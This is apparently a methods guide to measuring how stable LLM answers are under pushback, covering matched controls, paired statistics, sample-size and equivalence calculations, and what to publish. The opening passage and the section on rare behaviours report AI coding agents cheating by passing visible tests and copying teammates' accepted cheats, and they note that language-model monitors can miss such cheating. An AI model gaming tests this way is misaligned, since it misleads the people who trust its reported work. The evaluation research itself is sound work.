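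Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The comparison within teams isn't fully controlled, because the cheats came from live teammates and would have been more common on problems that invite cheating.

Vaid therefore planted the submissions in later experiments, and also found that the team instructions had a separate effect. These instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty file, 30 of 68 lone agents that read this sentence cheated (44%), compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had not read it (6%). When only the number of accepted cheats in the file varied, 44% of agents cheated with none in the file and 96% with one.

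The controlled effect of one cheat is 52 points, which is well below 90 but still large. With 78 agents in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points if the runs were independent. The same change raised cheating by 77 points for GPT-4.1, from a baseline of 9%, and by 41 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, from a baseline of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

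Vaid explains the spread as social influence, in which agents infer from an accepted violation what the group tolerates. The acceptance labels did matter, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But the example seems to matter more than its attribution to a teammate. When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. In a test with lone agents, an unattributed snippet of cheating code raised the number of cheaters from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

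Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Exposure partly resulted from earlier cheating, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with planted submissions. The spread of cheating may also depend heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 submissions for a second programming problem contained a cheat.

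## Designing and reporting a stability baseline

An evaluator planning a baseline has to choose a control, how many answers to collect and what to publish. The choice of control depends on the claim, and a control that suits one claim can badly distort another.

### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim | Control | What the difference may still include |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | An exact repeat in a fresh conversation | Any cause other than chance, including a trivial change of wording |
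| This detail mattered | A paraphrase that changes about as much text but leaves the detail alone | Quirks of the words that express the detail |
| The pushback mattered | The same conversation with the disputing line deleted | The effect of receiving a longer message |
| The speaker mattered | The same assertion with no speaker named | Other effects of the words that introduce the speaker |

Some controls remove too little variation. For example, when a study tests whether a patient's sex affects a model's answers, subtracting only the flips seen on exact repeats leaves in the flips caused by the model's sensitivity to wording, as Yang and colleagues' medical test suggested.

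A control made by deleting a line may not isolate the effect of what the line says, because the message also becomes shorter. Gupta and colleagues added a sentence to a user's argument for a wrong answer: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." The share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned rose from 59.5% to 70.0%, while the shares for two Qwen models changed by about a percentage point or less. The Llama result is uncertain because the test had only about 40 questions per model, but it is a good reason to add a second control that replaces a long line with a neutral one of the same length.

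Other controls include part of the influence being measured, so subtracting their flip rate removes too much. Suppose 30% of answers flip after disagreement, 10% after a neutral second request and 18% after "Please double-check your answer". The excess is 20 percentage points over the neutral request but only 12 over "double-check", because that phrase hints at a mistake. A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning also subtracts too much. So does an unattributed assertion if the claim is that the model was influenced at all, because the false statement is part of that influence.

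Evaluators often can't tell how neutral a control is. They can then run two controls, one that probably subtracts too little and one that probably subtracts too much. If the excess is well above zero with both, the conclusion doesn't depend on which control is used.

### Choosing questions and collecting answers

The evaluator should fix the questions before seeing any answers, because choosing them by their results biases the baseline. Suppose a model answers each of 200 yes/no questions "yes" half the time. The evaluator asks each question twice and keeps the roughly 50 that got "yes" both times. If those same answers serve as the baseline, the flip rate is 0%, even though a new pair of answers to each question would disagree half the time.

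Researchers sometimes have to choose questions based on the model's answers, for example when a study needs boundary items. They should then use one set of draws to select the questions and a separate set to score them, as Huang and Zhang did in their moral test.

Each question needs several answers in each condition being compared. In a pushback test, these can all follow the same first answer, but then the results apply only to that first answer. Huang and Zhang therefore sampled two more first answers for each uncertain question. Swapping one first answer for another with the same verdict made almost no difference.

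Both arms need the same temperature, reasoning effort, answer format and length limit. Even the same length limit can affect the arms unequally. When Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the pushback to the question, the share of Qwen3-4B's replies that hit the limit rose from 21% to 38%. A reply cut off before its answer counted as not giving in, which could have created a false effect. When they adjusted for the cut-off replies, their estimated difference between two models changed only from 6.1 to 6.3 points.

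Unreadable replies raise a similar problem. Huang and Zhang excluded them, but where the rate of unreadable replies differed by more than 2 points between the two arms, they also tried counting them all as flips or all as non-flips. Their main results for fixed answer formats kept the same sign.

Models that reason before answering are harder to replay, because the visible reply is only part of what they produced. For GPT-6 Astra, Huang and Zhang attached the encrypted record of its original reasoning to each replay. They couldn't do this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its replays included its first answer but not the reasoning behind it.

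Alternating control and test requests also helps. If the evaluator runs every control on Monday and every test on Friday, a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the pushback.

### Analysing the results

The first section's example had 200 questions, with 60 flips after disagreement and 44 without it. Suppose that 140 of the first answers were right. A full report might then look like this:

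| Change | With disagreement | Line deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (of 140) | 30 | 18 | +12 |
| Wrong to right (of 60) | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer (of 60) | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| All flips (of 200) | 60 | 44 | +16 |

The total gives an excess flip rate of 8 points, and the other rows show that most of the extra flips were from right answers to wrong ones. The model has 132 right answers after disagreement, compared with 142 in the control, so the disagreement lowered its accuracy by 5 points.

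The interval depends on how many questions flipped in both arms. Suppose 20 did, so that 40 flipped only after disagreement and 24 only in the control. The standard error of the excess is then

√[((40 + 24)/200 − 0.08²) / 200] = 0.040

The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 15.8 points, which barely excludes zero. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to −0.6 to 16.6 points, so the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

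When each question has several draws, a bootstrap should resample whole questions, each with all its draws. Treating 20 draws from one question as 20 separate questions makes the confidence interval too narrow. Lin lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models. Yang and colleagues have released a Python package, cfprompt, that compares an edited prompt with its control.

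To claim that two models differ, an evaluator has to test the difference between them. Moving the formatting instruction lowered Llama's rate of giving in by 5.1 points, which was significant, and raised Qwen3-4B's by 0.7 points, which was not. Those two results don't show that the models differ, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be nearly equal. Gupta and colleagues compared the models directly on 188 shared questions and found a difference of 6.1 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.0475).

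The evaluator should also choose the main tests in advance. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice version, the difference between two models remains significant after correcting for the six tests they call primary, but not after correcting for all 41 in the paper. Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that their correction doesn't account for that choice.

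### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the evaluator expects 10% of answers to flip in the control and 20% in the test condition, and collects one second answer per question in each arm. The number of questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the expected difference, 0.10. The 1.96 sets the two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. V is the variance of the difference for one question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the general formula for paired comparisons, which for flips becomes

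V = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2C

where p₀ and p₁ are the two flip rates and C is the covariance, the share of questions that flip in both arms minus p₀p₁. If flips in the two arms are independent, C is zero and V is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The test then needs about 196 questions.

Flips are rarely independent, because a boundary item is likely to flip in both arms. This overlap makes the difference easier to detect:

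| Questions that flip in both arms | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 228 |
| 2% (independent) | 196 |
| 6% | 133 |
| 10% (every question that flips in the control also flips in the test) | 71 |

The last figure is optimistic because the answers to only about seven of the 71 questions would differ between the arms, and the formula is unreliable for such small counts. An evaluator who doesn't know the overlap can estimate it from a small pilot or plan for 196 questions.

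More draws per question also reduce the number of questions needed, up to a limit. Suppose a quarter of the questions are boundary items that flip 40% of the time in the control and 80% in the test condition, and the rest never flip. The overall rates are again 10% and 20%. The test needs about 102 questions with one draw per arm and about 39 with five. It would still need about 24 with unlimited draws, because the effect differs between questions and a small sample might include too many or too few boundary items.

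Five draws on each of 39 questions produce 195 answers per arm, compared with 102 for one draw on each of 102 questions, so averaging reduces the number of questions needed but increases the number of answers. If good questions are easy to write, the evaluator should add questions. If a physician must check each one, more draws may cost less. Either way, it is worth taking at least two draws per arm on some questions, because the evaluator cannot tell from single draws how much of the variation comes from the model's own instability.

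### Supporting a claim of no effect

A non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too small to find one. Huang and Zhang therefore call such results unresolved. To claim that an influence doesn't matter, the evaluator has to show that any effect is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the excess is below the upper margin, and the other whether it is above the lower margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

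Gupta and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-4B's 0.7-point change on 196 questions, with a margin of 4.5 points in either direction. The result passed (p = 0.0415), which implies a 90% interval of roughly −3 to 4 points. They rightly treat the same model's 8-point drop in the multiple-choice version as undecided, because the drop was not significant (p = 0.10) and the test had only 36 questions.

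The equivalence result applies only to objections that named no answer, which is narrower than their abstract suggests. When the objection named one, moving the same instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 4.8 points. That change was not significant either (p = 0.26), but it lies outside the 4.5-point margin. The margin is also nearly as large as the 5.1-point effect in Llama, so passing the test doesn't rule out an effect of 3 or 4 points.

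The margin should be the smallest effect that would matter in use. In the 919-question gender test from Yang and colleagues, the excess was 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.3. This result would barely pass with a margin of 3 points and would fail with a margin of 2.

Showing that an effect is small can take more data than finding a large one. If 10% of answers flip in each arm, and flips in one arm are independent of flips in the other, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points needs about 617 questions for 80% power.

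### When to measure the baseline again

A baseline applies to one model with particular questions and settings, so an evaluator should measure it again after changing the questions, temperature, reasoning effort or answer format.

A provider can also update a model without renaming it. Lin lists these silent updates as a common reason other researchers can't reproduce a study. He recommends that researchers record the model version and date of each query, and that the same laboratory rerun its tests.

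Rerunning a fixed set of prompts and comparing the new answers with the old ones can reveal a model update. If two answers from the same day disagree 10% of the time but answers a month apart disagree 25% of the time, something has changed. If the two rates match, that is weaker evidence that the model is the same, because an update could alter how it responds to pushback without changing its first answers. Anyone comparing sycophancy over time should therefore rerun the arms both with and without pushback.

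Gupta and colleagues ran one of their tests twice on an unchanged open-weight model. Naming an answer made the model follow the user more often, by 14.1 points in the first run and 13.5 in the second.

Results from a programming interface may not carry over to a chat app, even if the model has the same name. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that behaviour such as validating the user and softening criticism varies with how people access the model. Most evaluations use programming interfaces because they allow more control, but a claim about what chat users experience needs a baseline from the chat product.

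### Rare behaviours

Measuring a rare behaviour takes far more runs, because the result may depend on a handful of events. The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases. A Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

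If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be one cheat and the Claude models' 4.1% would be about five. No whole number of cheats in 125 runs gives 4.1%, so some runs may have been invalid or some scenarios may have had several variants.

With one cheat in 125 independent runs, the 95% interval is 0.02% to 4.4%, and with five it is 1.3% to 9.1%. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.21, so these counts would not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less. Detecting a difference between true rates of 0.8% and 4.1% with 80% power takes about 340 independent runs per model, or about 400 with the exact test, which is more reliable for small counts. Five variants of every scenario would give 625 runs per model, which would be enough if the runs were independent.

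Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about cheating in general. Five cheats could come from five scenarios or from one scenario in which the model cheated every time. In the second case, both models would have cheated in one scenario out of 25. Repeating the same scenarios hundreds of times would measure those scenarios precisely but wouldn't show how the models behave in others. Gray Swan's larger gaps are much less likely to be sampling noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, and noise could not plausibly turn that into 0.8%.

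Errors in detecting a behaviour matter more when the behaviour is rare. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in the full record of each run in its own evaluations. AISI describes its rates as lower-bound estimates because this monitor can miss cases. The rates are lower bounds only if there are fewer false alarms than misses. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheats would have a measured cheating rate of about 1%, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. When only a few runs are flagged, a person should therefore read all of them.

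### What to publish

Huang and Zhang conclude that a flip rate needs to come with the kind of pushback, the answer format, the matched control and a breakdown by distance from the model's boundary. If the questions have correct answers, they also want the direction of the flips. Together with Lin's checklist, this suggests publishing:

- the exact prompts for both arms, the raw replies and the control's own flip rate
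- the model version, access route, query dates and sampling settings
- how the evaluator chose the questions, and the rule for when to stop collecting answers
- the number of questions and of draws per question, with intervals that treat the question as the unit
- flips towards and away from the correct answer, with boundary items shown separately
- the number of unreadable or cut-off replies in each arm.

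Published studies often fall short of this. Some older ones had no matched control, and some recent ones filter questions to deal with differences in ability. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, counts flips only on questions the model first answered correctly, calls them "True Sycophancy" and describes this as controlling for baseline accuracy.

The filter keeps first answers that were right by luck, which would tend to make the model look more sycophantic in its weaker languages. In several settings, the study found higher sycophancy rates in the languages where the model was more accurate, so luck can't easily explain that finding. Measuring how much of each rate the pushback caused would still require a replay without it.
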